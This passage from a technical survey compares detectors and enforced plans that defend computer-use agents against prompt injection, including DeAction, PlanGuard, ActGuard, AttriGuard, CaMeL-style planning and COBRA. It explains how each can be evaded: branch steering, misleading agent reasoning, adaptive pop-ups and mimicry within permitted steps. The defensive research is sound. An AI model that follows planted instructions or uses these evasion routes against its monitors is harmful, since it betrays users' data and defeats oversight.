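The longer analysis makes DeAction more precise, but it also allows some misaligned actions that the fast check had not cleared. On a sample of 566 steps, the fast check alone had a precision of 70.6% and a recall of 86.7%. With both stages, precision rose to 85.4% and recall fell to 75.1%.

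### DeAction on live agents

The researchers also ran DeAction with three working agents, using GPT-5.1 Instant as the judge. They took the ordinary tasks from OSWorld and the attacks from RedTeamCUA, a benchmark in which agents come across planted instructions while browsing.

| Agent | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
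| OpenAI CUA | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

Attack success drops sharply and consistently, but the attack test had only 50 tasks, so the 2% for OpenCUA-72B is a single successful attack. The researchers chose the tasks on which attacks had worked most often before, but the attacks were not tailored to DeAction. Small changes in the last column don't mean much, because the scores without DeAction came from a public leaderboard rather than new runs.

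On OpenCUA-72B, Task Shield and InferAct each reduced attack success only to 22%. However, the agent completed more of the users' tasks under attack with InferAct (70%) than with DeAction (60%).

An average step took 28.1 seconds, of which DeAction's checks took 7.2. The fast check approved 45% of actions, in 3.2 seconds on average. DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agent corrected 78% of those, usually at the first attempt. A step counted as corrected if DeAction accepted a later proposal, so the 78% could include steps where the agent's original action was fine.

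DeAction flagged steps almost as often without an attacker, at 15.88% on the ordinary OSWorld tasks compared with 17.80% in the attack tests. Some of the flags on ordinary tasks will have been real mistakes by the agent and others false alarms, but none were hijacks. A flag from DeAction is therefore weak evidence of an attack. This doesn't matter much if a flag only makes the agent try again, which takes some time. If every flag went to a person, a 15-step task with no attacker would interrupt them more than twice on average.

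Using the smaller GPT-5 mini for the fast check and the history descriptions cut the cost from about 1.1 cents per step to 0.4 cents. Attack success was then 8% on all three agents. Using it for the longer analysis made detection noticeably worse.

### Where DeAction goes wrong

Some planted instructions look like part of the task. In one case, the user wanted to replicate a project and told the agent to look in a document for instructions on downloading a dataset. An attacker had added an instruction to open ten terminals. After downloading the dataset, the agent opened more terminals and repeated the download. DeAction accepted these actions because the document called for them. As with the to-do list, the user had told the agent to rely on text that somebody else could change.

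A similar instruction got past the fast check in another run, so the longer analysis never ran. The fast check can make DeAction quicker, but it also means an attacker needs to get past only the simpler check.

Other errors come from misreading the screen. When an agent making a presentation clicked on the Slide menu, DeAction mistook the coordinates for the Window menu and flagged a sensible click. In another task, an agent selected all the text in a document and clicked on the toolbar. DeAction classified the click as a formatting change and allowed it, but it would open the Print dialog. Any system that judges clicks from coordinates will have this problem, even if it interprets the user's request perfectly.

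DeAction can also judge relevance too narrowly. When a user asked for a copy of a code repository, the agent closed an unneeded file manager window before opening a terminal. DeAction correctly identified what the click did but flagged it as counterproductive.

DeAction's prompt is also strict about pop-ups. It treats clicking on an advertisement as misaligned, and also clicking the button that closes it, because an attacker can make a close button lead anywhere. But in Ding and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 Opus often protected itself from fake dialogs by dismissing them, and DeAction might well flag an agent for doing so. Sometimes an agent also has to close a pop-up because it covers a button the agent needs.

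### Whether the judge should read the agent's reasoning

DeAction deliberately ignores the agent's reasoning and relies on the actions and the screen, so it can work with commercial models that hide their reasoning. Ignoring the reasoning also prevents a hijacked agent from using it to mislead the judge. For example, an agent might write "I need to forward these messages so the supplier can confirm the invoice", and a judge that read this could wrongly decide that forwarding them serves the user's request.

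Withholding the reasoning only partly isolates the judge. DeAction still receives the screenshot containing the stranger's email and has to recognise the email as an attack. AgentVisor's judge doesn't have this weakness, but it couldn't tell what a click would hit.

The agent's reasoning would also have been useful in some of the cases DeAction got wrong. If the agent had written that it was closing the file manager to open a terminal, the judge would have had a good explanation for the click. If it had written that it was opening the Slide menu, the judge might have rechecked the coordinates. The reasoning can also be evidence against the agent, as in the RETA runs where the agent called the injected goal untrusted and then pursued it.

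There isn't much evidence on which effect is larger. Detection in DIBench was much worse when the detector also received the user's task and the agent's planning text, but the detector's instructions had also changed. AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning and DeAction doesn't, but they differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the reasoning. Ning and colleagues varied the history, the stages and the models in DeAction, but didn't test a version that reads the reasoning. Running DeAction with and without the reasoning on MisActBench would be a fairly direct test. The results for hijacked and innocent steps would need to be reported separately, because the reasoning could easily improve the judge's verdicts on innocent steps and worsen them on hijacked ones.

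A developer could also let the judge use the agent's reasoning to raise an alarm but never to cancel one. A hijacked agent then couldn't avoid an alarm by writing a good excuse. But the judge would still flag the agent that closed the file manager, even if it had clearly explained why.

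## Checking actions against a plan written before untrusted content is read

Before anything reads untrusted content such as the inbox, a separate component writes a reference plan from the user's request and a list of the available tools. The plan gives a detector more detail than the request does, and an attacker can't influence it as they can the agent's stated plan. It is specific to one task, whereas fixed rules such as AgentSpec's apply to every task.

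*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally models a reference agent that executes a plan one step at a time, with a counter marking its position. An agent built on a language model can either take the next step of the plan or make an injected call, which does not advance the counter. A hijacked agent can therefore make the injected call and then resume the plan, as in the invoice example, so a detector has to compare every action with the plan.

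### A plan for the March invoice

For an agent with named tools, a planner that had seen only the request might write:

1. `search_mail("March invoice")`
2. `open_message(a result of the search)`
3. `download_attachment(the PDF in that message)`
4. `move_file(the PDF, "Invoices")`

The hijacked run then compares with the plan as follows.

| What the agent does | Is it in the plan? |
|---|---|
| Searches for "March invoice" | Yes |
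| Opens the stranger's message | Yes, because the planner couldn't know which result to open |
| Forwards recent mail to the stranger | No |
| Opens the supplier's message | Yes, if the plan allows opening a second result |
| Downloads the PDF and moves it to Invoices | Yes |

Forwarding the mail is the only step outside the plan. But if the stranger's message had contained a fake invoice and the agent had saved it, every step would have been in the plan and the detector would have missed the attack. The detector could also easily raise a false alarm if the Invoices folder didn't exist, because a sensible agent would create it and the plan doesn't include that step.

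### PlanGuard: an isolated planner with a second check

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, describe a detector of this kind. Its planner $P$ receives the user's instruction $I$ and the tool descriptions $T$, and returns a set of permitted actions, each with a tool name and parameters:

$$S_{\mathrm{ref}} = P(I, T) = \{a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_k\}$$

When the agent proposes an action, PlanGuard looks for it in the set of permitted actions. It allows an identical action and blocks any action whose tool isn't in the set. If the tool is in the set but the parameters differ, a language model decides whether the difference matters. For example, the planner might write a date as "last_week" and the agent as "lastweek". Because the permitted actions form a set, PlanGuard doesn't check their order or how often the agent repeats them.

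Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection cases with 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attackers'. DeepSeek-V3.2 served as the agent, the planner and the second check. They instructed the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to injections wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. Attacks then succeeded 72.8% of the time without PlanGuard and 0% with it.

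Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it raised false alarms in 27.00% of innocent cases in one half of the benchmark and 38.01% in the other. The second check reduced these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%, or 1.49% overall. PlanGuard needs one extra model call to write the plan and another when parameters differ, but Gong and Deng report no timings.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. With so many separate attacker tools, most of the attacks probably needed a tool that wasn't in the plan, and blocking unlisted tools is the easy part. The test says little about attacks that use a permitted tool with altered parameters, which are the ones the second check has to judge:

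$$V = M_{\mathrm{verify}}(I, S_{\mathrm{ref}}, a_{\mathrm{act}}, r_{\mathrm{act}})$$

Here $a_{\mathrm{act}}$ is the proposed action and $r_{\mathrm{act}}$ is the reasoning the agent wrote before it. Showing this reasoning to the checking model lets the attacker influence the check, because the agent may have read the injection by the time it writes the reasoning. Suppose the stranger claims by email that invoices now belong in a shared folder, which outsiders can open. The agent proposes moving the PDF there and writes that the supplier has changed the filing rules. The action uses a tool in the plan and differs only in the folder, and the checking model has read a plausible explanation for that difference.

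Gong and Deng criticise other defences for asking an agent to analyse its own intent, since an injection that controls the agent probably controls its reasoning too. Their second check has a milder form of the same weakness. They discuss attackers who know the defence and hide instructions in the parameters, though a date or currency field would often reject such instructions. They do not discuss attackers who know the defence and use misleading reasoning.

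The PlanGuard paper acknowledges that the method has trouble with requests such as "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can expect a payment, but it can't know the amount or the account in advance. The invoice task has the same problem, because the planner can't know which message is the supplier's.

### ActGuard: predicting the next tool

A plan for a whole task can easily go wrong without any attack. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, predict only one step ahead. When the agent chooses its current action $a_t$, it also names one to three tools it might need next:

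$$(a_t, F^{t+1}) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, H_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's model, $q$ is the user's request, $H_t$ is the history of earlier actions and their results, and $F^{t+1}$ is the set of tools predicted for the next step.

These predictions don't amount to a reference plan, because the history includes every email and web page the agent has read so far and lacks only the result of the current action. When the agent decides to open the stranger's message, it has seen the search results but not the text of the message. It would probably predict a download next, so forwarding mail would stand out. But by the following step, the planted instructions are in the history. An attacker who told the agent to wait a step or two before forwarding might get the forwarding tool into the predicted set first. Instructions in the preview line of the search results could do the same.

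ActGuard partly compensates by checking predicted tools as well. If the agent chooses a tool that was in the set, ActGuard searches the earlier results for text that matches the arguments, such as the recipient's address. If the tool was not in the set, ActGuard retrieves the passages most closely related to the action and calculates how much each one favoured the unexpected tool:

$$d_s(f) = \frac{\log P(f \mid q, H_t) - \log P(f \mid q, H_t \setminus s)}{|f|}, \qquad \Delta(s) = d_s(f_t) - d_s(f')$$

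Here $d_s(f)$ is the boost that passage $s$ gives to tool $f$, $H_t \setminus s$ is the history without that passage, and $|f|$ is the number of tokens in the tool's name. The score $\Delta(s)$ compares the boost for $f_t$, the tool the agent chose, with the boost for $f'$, the most likely of the predicted tools. Suppose that removing the stranger's instructions lowers the probability of forwarding from 0.8 to 0.1 and raises the probability of downloading from 0.1 to 0.8. If each name is one token long, the score is $\log 8 + \log 8 \approx 4.2$, which is above the threshold of zero. A small open model supplies the probabilities, so the score measures the passage's effect on that model, which may differ from its effect on the agent.

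A verifier, which is another language model, then reads the suspicious passages. If it finds an injection, ActGuard masks those passages and the agent chooses again. On AgentDyn, with 60 ordinary tasks and 560 attack cases, adding ActGuard changed the results like this:

| Agent's model | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51.07% → 2.14% | 35.36% → 47.50% | 46.67% → 48.33% |
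| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.11% → 2.32% | 7.68% → 26.07% | 5.00% → 26.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.36% → 0.00% | 67.68% → 57.50% | 70.00% → 60.00% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the three, resisted most attacks without ActGuard, and adding ActGuard lowered its task completion by ten points. For an agent like this, the defence may do more harm than good unless the attacks it stops are very damaging.

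Wang and colleagues report false alarms per passage rather than per run. With GPT-5 mini as the verifier, recall was 97.43% and precision 87.50%, so about one in eight flagged passages was not an injection. With GPT-4o mini, precision fell to 68.99%, and the agent completed only 23.96% of tasks under attack, presumably because ActGuard had masked text the agent needed. In the overhead comparison, ActGuard roughly doubled the time per task, from 53.5 to 105.7 seconds, and raised the token cost by about a quarter.

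Two adaptive attacks failed to raise the success rate. One repeated the injection many times, and the other added an instruction for any safety auditor to approve the text. Neither was designed to influence which tools were predicted.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well plans match what agents do. Without an attack, one-step predictions for GPT-4o mini were right 65.89% of the time, and plans for whole tasks 10.17% of the time. The difference may arise because a whole-task plan has to get every step right. If each step independently had a 65.89% chance of being right, a plan of five or six steps would be entirely right about 10% of the time. With either method, a detector that raised an alarm at every mismatch would raise too many false alarms to be usable. ActGuard avoids this by treating a mismatch only as a reason to look for evidence.

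### AttriGuard: rerunning the agent with weaker instructions

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, use no plan at all. They ask whether the agent would still take an action if outside content could inform it but not direct it. For a proposed tool call $c$, they define the control effect of that content as

$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

where $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the real content, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability if the content had lost its power to steer the agent. A large value suggests that the content caused the call. Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison with a second run:

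1. A language model rewrites everything the tools have returned. It turns structured data into sentences and direct address into the third person. An order to send a report, for instance, turns into a remark that the text calls for sending one. A stricter setting also weakens the reasons given for an action.
2. The agent chooses its next action again, with the same request and past actions but the rewritten content. Keeping the past actions fixed prevents small differences from accumulating over a long task.
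3. AttriGuard looks for the original call among the new ones. If the tool is missing, it blocks the call. If the tool matches but the arguments don't, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request.

In the invoice task, the rewritten email would state that its text asks the agent to forward recent mail to an outside address. An agent rerun with this version would probably download the attachment instead, so AttriGuard would block the forwarding. The original agent keeps the unaltered email, so the rewriting can't damage details it needs, such as an account number.

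He et al. tested AttriGuard with four models, all now old, on 882 attack cases from AgentDojo. These excluded cases in which the user lets untrusted content decide what the agent does, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file". Four fixed attacks, which had succeeded up to 33% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, never succeeded with AttriGuard.

AttriGuard was also tested against an automated attacker that had full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases (6.56%) with Gemini and six (9.84%) with Llama 3.3 70B. Three other defences tested with Gemini failed in 30% to 82% of the cases. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there. Visiting the site was then a plausible part of the user's task, and the rerun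 agent did it too.

He et al. don't report a false-positive rate for AttriGuard, but its effect on ordinary tasks gives some indication. Overall completion rose from 57.61% to 67.39% with Gemini and fell from 59.78% to 54.35% with Llama. On travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, Llama's completion fell by about 20%, and the researchers attribute this to harmless calls that didn't recur in the rerun. Agents with AttriGuard took about three times as long as those without it and, with Llama, used about twice as many tokens.

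### When the action is a click

All three systems check calls whose names reveal a lot about what they do. An action such as `click(1306, 894)` has no fixed meaning, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. None of the three methods would carry over without major changes:

- **PlanGuard:** The planner can't list coordinates on a screen it hasn't seen. Nearly every plan would include clicking, so PlanGuard would rarely block a click outright and would pass most of them to the check that reads the agent's reasoning.
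- **ActGuard:** Predicting that the next action will be a click is almost always correct and almost never informative. Searching earlier emails for the numbers 1306 and 894 wouldn't help either. On one part of AgentDyn, removing the check on arguments raised attack success from 3.0% to 24.5%, even with named tools.
- **AttriGuard:** Rewriting a screenshot would mean changing the text in an image while leaving the buttons in place. The rerun might also click a slightly different point on the same button, and the model that compares the arguments doesn't see the screen.

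In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to MELON, which reruns an agent with the user's request hidden. They argue that clicks and keystrokes reveal little about the task and that a live desktop is generally impossible to reproduce exactly.

If the checker first translates each click into a named action, as DeAction does, an attacker could again influence the check through the screenshot, even if the plan itself were safe.

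### A branching plan the agent must follow

Foerster and colleagues go further and make the agent follow the plan. They adapt CaMeL, an earlier system for agents with named tools, by dividing the work between two models. A planner that never sees the screen writes a complete program from the user's request. As the program runs, a second model looks at the screen and answers questions such as where a button is, but it can't change the program.

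The planner has to provide for whatever might be on the screen. A shortened program for the invoice might look like this:

```
click(find("the search box"))
type("March invoice")
click(find("the supplier's message"))
if check("the message has an attachment"):
    click(find("the download button"))
else:
    click(find("the link to the invoice"))
```

Real programs are much longer. Those for OSWorld tasks averaged 213 lines, with 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo plans. About half the steps in an OSWorld program were fallbacks that a given run never used.

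Foerster and colleagues measured how much of their ability agents keep under an enforced plan. They took the tasks that each of three agents had completed on its own within 15 steps and repeated them with the plan enforced.

| Model that reads the screen | Tasks it completed alone | Completed with a plan, one attempt | Completed with a plan, at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |
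| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |

The five-attempt figures assume that something can recognise the successful attempt. That assumption is reasonable in a test environment that resets after each attempt, but an agent working in a real mailbox can't take back emails it sent in earlier attempts, so the one-attempt figures are a better guide to everyday use.

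Foerster and colleagues also report that planning improved the performance of UI-TARS, a small model, by up to 19%, but that figure compares three attempts with a plan to one attempt without. With one attempt each, UI-TARS did slightly worse with a plan, completing 51 of the 339 tasks that the benchmark can score automatically, compared with 60 without a plan.

The planner seems to matter more than the model reading the screen. Three screen-reading models scored within 3.3 points of each other on the same 60 tasks after five attempts. Nine planners were tested on 17 tasks and completed between 4 and 12. These planners are all old now, and current models would probably lose less performance. The planned agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary one.

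### Steering the agent down a permitted branch

An enforced plan prevents an attacker from adding steps, but the attacker can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The program for the invoice has a branch for suppliers who send a link instead of an attachment. An attacker could send a message that looks like the supplier's, with no attachment and a link to a malicious site. The screen-reading model correctly detects that there is no attachment, and the program clicks the link. Each fallback added to help the agent finish ordinary tasks gives an attacker another branch to exploit.

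Foerster and colleagues built an attack that puts a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Programs for web tasks usually begin by looking for a cookie notice and accepting it. The screen-reading model found the fake one, the program clicked it, and the agent landed on the attacker's page. In another attack, they altered an advertisement's pixels so that the model selected the wrong link elsewhere on the page and produced a plausible reason for the selection.

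Other models then checked the answers to detect the steering. One check compared the answer with the browser's internal record of the page. It flagged 6 of 10 attacks with simple advertisements but also stopped 4 of 17 innocent tasks. Adding a model that checked the screenshot caught 5 of 10 attacks with a more flexible type of advertisement and stopped 3 of the 17 innocent tasks. Most of the false alarms came from genuine cookie notices. These tests are small, but they suggest that enforcing a plan doesn't remove the need for a good detector.

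The plan does limit what steering can achieve. To forward the user's mail, the attacker would have to make the screen-reading model give the wrong location for several buttons in a row. Even then, the invoice program would never enter the stranger's address, because the only text it types is "March invoice". Stealing data is much easier if the user's task involves reading something and sending it to somebody, because the program then already contains the necessary steps.

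### Limiting what each branch can do

Zingrillo and colleagues tested steering more widely with STEER-Bench, a benchmark of 101 tasks. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with an enforced plan, so the plan alone barely helped. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, their system, COBRA, also sets limits on each branch of the plan, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. COBRA checks these limits when the computer sends a web request rather than when the agent clicks, because only the request reveals the operation.

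With COBRA, no attack succeeded. COBRA kept 97% of the planned agent's performance on ordinary tasks and raised four false alarms in 138 runs, or 2.9%. However, an attack counted as successful only if its harmful action broke the limits in force at that point, and COBRA enforces those same limits. The result therefore shows that the enforcement works, but not that the planner always chooses limits tight enough to prevent harm.

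COBRA can restrict individual operations on a site only if it has a description of them. It can then let the agent download an attachment from a web-based mailbox but not send mail. Otherwise it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts, and both of those operations may go to the same site. It also can't stop actions that send no web request, such as deleting a file on the computer.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes SA-CUA, a system that lets the planner see part of the screen. SA-CUA hides everything by default, then reveals the parts that outsiders can't change, such as a program's menus. It blocks clicks and typing in the hidden parts. If the task needs something from a hidden part, SA-CUA compares it with a source the attacker can't influence. For the invoice, it could perhaps tell the supplier from the stranger by comparing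 the sender's address with the user's list of trusted contacts.

An agent using SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks adapted from the RedTeamCUA benchmark, compared with 18.5% when the planner saw nothing. No attacks succeeded against SA-CUA. Hiding harmless parts of the screen may therefore cause much of the performance loss from enforced planning. The remaining risk is that SA-CUA wrongly reveals something an outsider wrote, though Seip and colleagues found no such leaks of free text in their tests.

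### Enforcement compared with detection

False alarms from a detector and failed tasks under an enforced plan often happen because the planner left out a legitimate step, such as creating a missing Invoices folder. With a detector, the agent can still propose that step and a person or another model can approve it, but an agent that must follow the plan can't propose it at all.

Enforcing a plan written in advance doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Once a CaMeL program is finished, no wording can add a new call to it, whereas an attacker with enough attempts can sometimes get past AttriGuard. In a comparison by He and colleagues on AgentDojo with Gemini, both defences stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed 67.39% of ordinary tasks with AttriGuard and 38.04% with CaMeL. CaMeL also took about five times as long.

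Neither approach deals well with an attack that stays within the plan, because the steered agent does only what the planner allowed, so a detector finds no mismatch. COBRA's limits help because they restrict what a step can do as well as where it comes in the program.

According to Foerster and colleagues, another advantage of a complete plan is that the user can inspect and approve it before it runs. That could work for the four-step invoice plan, but few people would read 213 lines of code before letting an agent save a PDF.

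## Attacks that imitate permitted behaviour

A detector that compares behaviour with a description of what is permitted can't catch an attack made up entirely of permitted steps. Researchers have spent more than twenty years studying mimicry attacks, which exploit this limitation, in detectors that monitor system calls. The same limitation applies to detectors for hijacked agents.

### When an attacker can avoid every alarm

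Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, start with two sets of system-call sequences. Let $A$ be the sequences that the detector accepts, and $G$ the sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. The attacker can reach the goal without raising an alarm if and only if the two sets overlap:

$$A \cap G \neq \varnothing$$

An attacker needs only one sequence that carries out the attack and that the detector accepts, so a detector could catch every attack in a test collection and still miss an attacker who looks for such a sequence. Wagner and Soto assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, since a popular detector is hard to keep secret. They also assume that the attacker can roughly predict what the detector has learned, since the same program behaves similarly on similar machines.

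A loose model makes $A$ larger. The program that saves an email attachment makes seven calls in a normal run, and its automaton accepts only four sequences of that length. These differ in how often the program reads and writes. Suppose a designer saves time by allowing `open`, `read`, `write` and `close` in any order, with repeats, before `exit`. The detector then accepts $4^6 = 4{,}096$ sequences of seven calls. An attacker needs only one useful sequence among the extra ones, although most of them are probably useless.

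The automaton also accepts the run that saves an attachment over the file that controls who may log in, because it ignores arguments. According to Wagner and Soto, almost every detector of this kind ignored both the arguments and the results of calls.

Making the model more precise can remove only part of the overlap. If a model is built to raise no false alarms, $A$ still includes any harmful behaviour that the program's own code can produce.

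Designers can use the same condition to test a detector. In Forrest's method with windows of six calls, whether the next call is acceptable depends only on the previous five, so $A$ is a finite automaton. If $G$ is also one, software can check whether they overlap, which took less than a second in Wagner and Soto's tests. *Automated discovery of mimicry attacks* (2006) defines the goal as an unsafe state of the computer rather than a list of harmful calls. Its software searches the accepted sequences for any that lead to that state.

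### The test on a file server

Wagner and Soto tried this on pH, a descendant of Forrest's system. It was protecting an FTP server, a program for transferring files, and had learned normal behaviour from two days of large downloads. pH detected a publicly available attack in its original form, and their search found no accepted sequence equivalent to it, but did find one for a modified attack with similarly harmful results. The new sequence caused no mismatches, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have helped.

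They checked the sequence against the learned database but did not run the attack on a protected machine. They tested only one program, one attack and one detector, and acknowledge that their results show the risk exists but not how large it is.

Some attacks do harm without making any suspicious system calls. Wagner and Soto imagine a compromised mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from a company's chief executive. The closest equivalent for a computer-use agent is a false report. An injection could make the agent tell the user the wrong invoice total, and a detector that checked only clicks and keystrokes would miss it.

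### Checking arguments, and attacks that change only data

The obvious response was to check the arguments passed to system calls. *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments* (Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues, 2003) modelled the values that a program normally passes. Such a detector could detect a program saving an attachment to the login file, because the program had never written there. It would have more trouble with a harmful value that looked ordinary.

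In 2005, most attacks on a program's memory made it run different code. *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2005) showed that an attacker could instead leave the code and its order of execution alone and change only the data the program used to make decisions. Chen and colleagues did this to real FTP, SSH, Telnet and web servers, and in each case got the same level of access as an attack that took over the program's code.

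An SSH server, which lets people log in to a computer remotely, keeps a value in memory recording whether the user has given a valid password. An attacker who changes that value can log in without a valid password. The server then behaves as it does for any logged-in user, so its system calls look normal.

Chen and colleagues expected argument checks to catch some of these attacks. The web server attack makes the server start a command line, which would be an unusual argument. But the SSH attack changes no argument, so an argument check would miss it. Defences that restrict a program to its own code would also miss it, although they stop mimicry attacks of the kind Wagner and Soto described, where the attacker has taken over the program.

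Later detectors tracked how values move through a program. *Dataflow anomaly detection* (Bhatkar, Chaturvedi and Sekar, 2006) describes a detector that learns relationships between the arguments of different calls. For example, a rule might require the program to write to the file that the user selected earlier. Cavallaro and Sekar (2011) also tracked which data came from untrusted input. They pointed out that previous detectors had all ignored the arguments to operations such as `read` and `write`, which allowed a versatile form of mimicry that their method prevented.

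However, Chen and colleagues noted that one system for tracking untrusted data slowed programs by a factor of 5 to 37. It could also raise false alarms, because some programs legitimately use untrusted data as arguments. In *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, Chong (2025) still describes the threat from such attacks as inadequately addressed.

A prompt injection is more like these data attacks than like taking over a program, because it changes only what the model reads. An agent also has to use untrusted data all the time. It can't save the supplier's invoice without clicking on something the supplier sent, so a rule against acting on untrusted data would keep it from completing the task.

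Data attacks on ordinary programs were difficult to build. Chen and colleagues needed detailed knowledge of each program, and failed to construct an attack on Sendmail because they didn't know it well enough. Lack of such knowledge is probably much less of an obstacle with agents, because an attacker can describe the goal in ordinary language and leave the model to work out how to operate the mail program.

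### Hiding in a history of the whole computer

More recent detectors use a provenance graph, a record of which programs, files and network connections affected one another. If a browser downloads a file that starts a new program, and that program contacts an unknown server, the graph links all three events. This should make mimicry harder, because the harmful steps stay linked to their origin.

In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues tested five such detectors with more than 100 attack graphs, and could disguise every attack from every detector without changing what the attack did. In a live demonstration against three of the detectors, an attacker who had read the computer's logs avoided all three. An attacker with only a rough idea of what the computer normally did completely avoided two. The third raised no alarm either, but it ranked some of the attacker's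 harmless cover activity among the most unusual events.

The graphs contained the evidence, but the detectors didn't use all of it. To work quickly, they compressed each graph, or selected parts of it, into a short numerical summary and compared that with summaries of normal behaviour. In a summary of the whole graph, a large amount of ordinary activity can outweigh a small amount of harmful activity.

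Most of the experiments assumed that the attacker had access to the training logs. Knowing how the detectors worked also mattered. In seven days, a general-purpose learning program failed to disguise any attack from the simplest detector. Goyal and colleagues suggested judging smaller parts of the graph, so that ordinary activity elsewhere has less effect on the result. They did not test this, and two years later *MirGuard* (2025) reported that few researchers had proposed defences against this kind of manipulation.

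For agents, this is a good argument for judging each action separately. A detector that gave the whole March invoice session one score might miss a single forwarded message among many sensible steps. Judging each action avoids this problem but still requires information about earlier steps, which often comes from a summary. DeAction's brief descriptions of past steps could omit something important, such as which message a file came from.

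### What an attacker needs against each comparison

The condition $A \cap G \neq \varnothing$ also applies to GUI actions, but the accepted set depends on what the detector compares them with. If it compares an action $a$ with the agent's stated plan $s$, it accepts

$$A_{\text{plan}} = \{(s, a) : a \text{ does what } s \text{ says}\}$$

The detector accepts any action paired with a sentence that correctly describes it. Every harmful click has such a sentence, so no action is always rejected. In a plan-level hijack, the agent routinely writes that sentence itself, so the attacker needs no extra effort to make the two match and doesn't need to know that a detector exists.

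Comparing the agent's intentions with its actions limits an attacker who can cause only action-level hijacks, but barely hinders one who can put readable text on the screen. Against the latter, it at most requires the agent to write down what it is about to do, which helps if something else reads the plan and judges whether it is acceptable.

The user's request and a reference plan rule out some actions, such as forwarding mail to a stranger during the invoice task. The attacker then needs a goal that the agent can reach through steps that seem to serve the task. Whether such a goal exists depends a lot on the request.

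| User's request | Harm possible through steps of an expected type | Detail that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Save the March invoice | The agent saves a fake invoice | Who sent the message |
| Send the invoice to my accountant | The agent sends it to the attacker | The recipient's address |
| Pay this bill | The agent pays the attacker | The account number |
| Find the cheapest hotel | The agent signs in on a fake page | The web address |

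In each row, the type of action is one a judge would expect, or at least might accept. Only the target, recipient or destination is wrong. A detector that checks only whether the agent may send email or click a button has the same flaw as one that checks calls to `open` without checking the file name.

Reference plans often leave these details blank, as the invoice plan does with "a result of the search", so those arguments aren't checked against the plan. Branch steering uses the same kind of gap.

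The detector must compare against a value from a source the attacker can't change, such as the user's contact list. The timing of the check also matters. Chen and colleagues describe a type of data attack that changes a user's input after the program has validated it. A detector that reads the recipient's address only when the agent types it could miss a later change, so it is safer to read it again just before the agent clicks Send.

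An attacker can still do some harm even if the detector checks every detail. When the user asks for any nice restaurant, an attacker could steer the agent towards a particular one. A detector strict enough to block that choice would also reject some restaurants the user would have been happy with.

### Adaptive attacks on DeAction

The detector DeAction, which compares each proposed click with the user's request, reduced attack success by at least 90% in tests by Ning and colleagues. Those attacks were fixed in advance and took no account of the detector. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested DeAction and other defences against an attacker who knows how they work.

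The AdaptiveVPI benchmark has 360 pages based on ten real websites. Half are for a computer-use agent that sees only screenshots, and half are for a browser agent that also receives a list of the page's elements. Each page shows a pop-up that resembles an ordinary notice, such as a sign-in request. Clicking its button downloads a file, opens a sign-in form or opens a page that asks for permission. The button's destination is in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

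An attack counted as a compromise if, before any alarm, the agent requested the file, typed something into the sign-in form or granted the permission. The websites were local copies and the files were harmless. The adaptive attacker knew each defence's rules but not its model's weights. It had up to ten attempts per page, with feedback from the defence.

| Agent and attack | Compromise with no defence | Compromise with DeAction |
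|---|---|---|
| Computer-use agent, fixed | 92.0% | 60.9% |
| Computer-use agent, adaptive | Not reported | 88.3% |
| Browser agent, fixed | 89.3% | 70.4% |
| Browser agent, adaptive | Not reported | 74.1% |

DeAction prevented about a third of the compromises of the computer-use agent under fixed attacks. Under adaptive attacks, the compromise rate rose to 88.3%, but some of that rise may have come from pages that were better at persuading the agent, rather than at evading DeAction. Two other detectors, which had raised no alarms on the fixed pages, provide a rough estimate of this effect. With them, the compromise rate rose from 92.0% to about 96% or 97%. If the adaptive pages would achieve roughly that rate without any defence, DeAction prevented less than a tenth of the compromises they would have caused.

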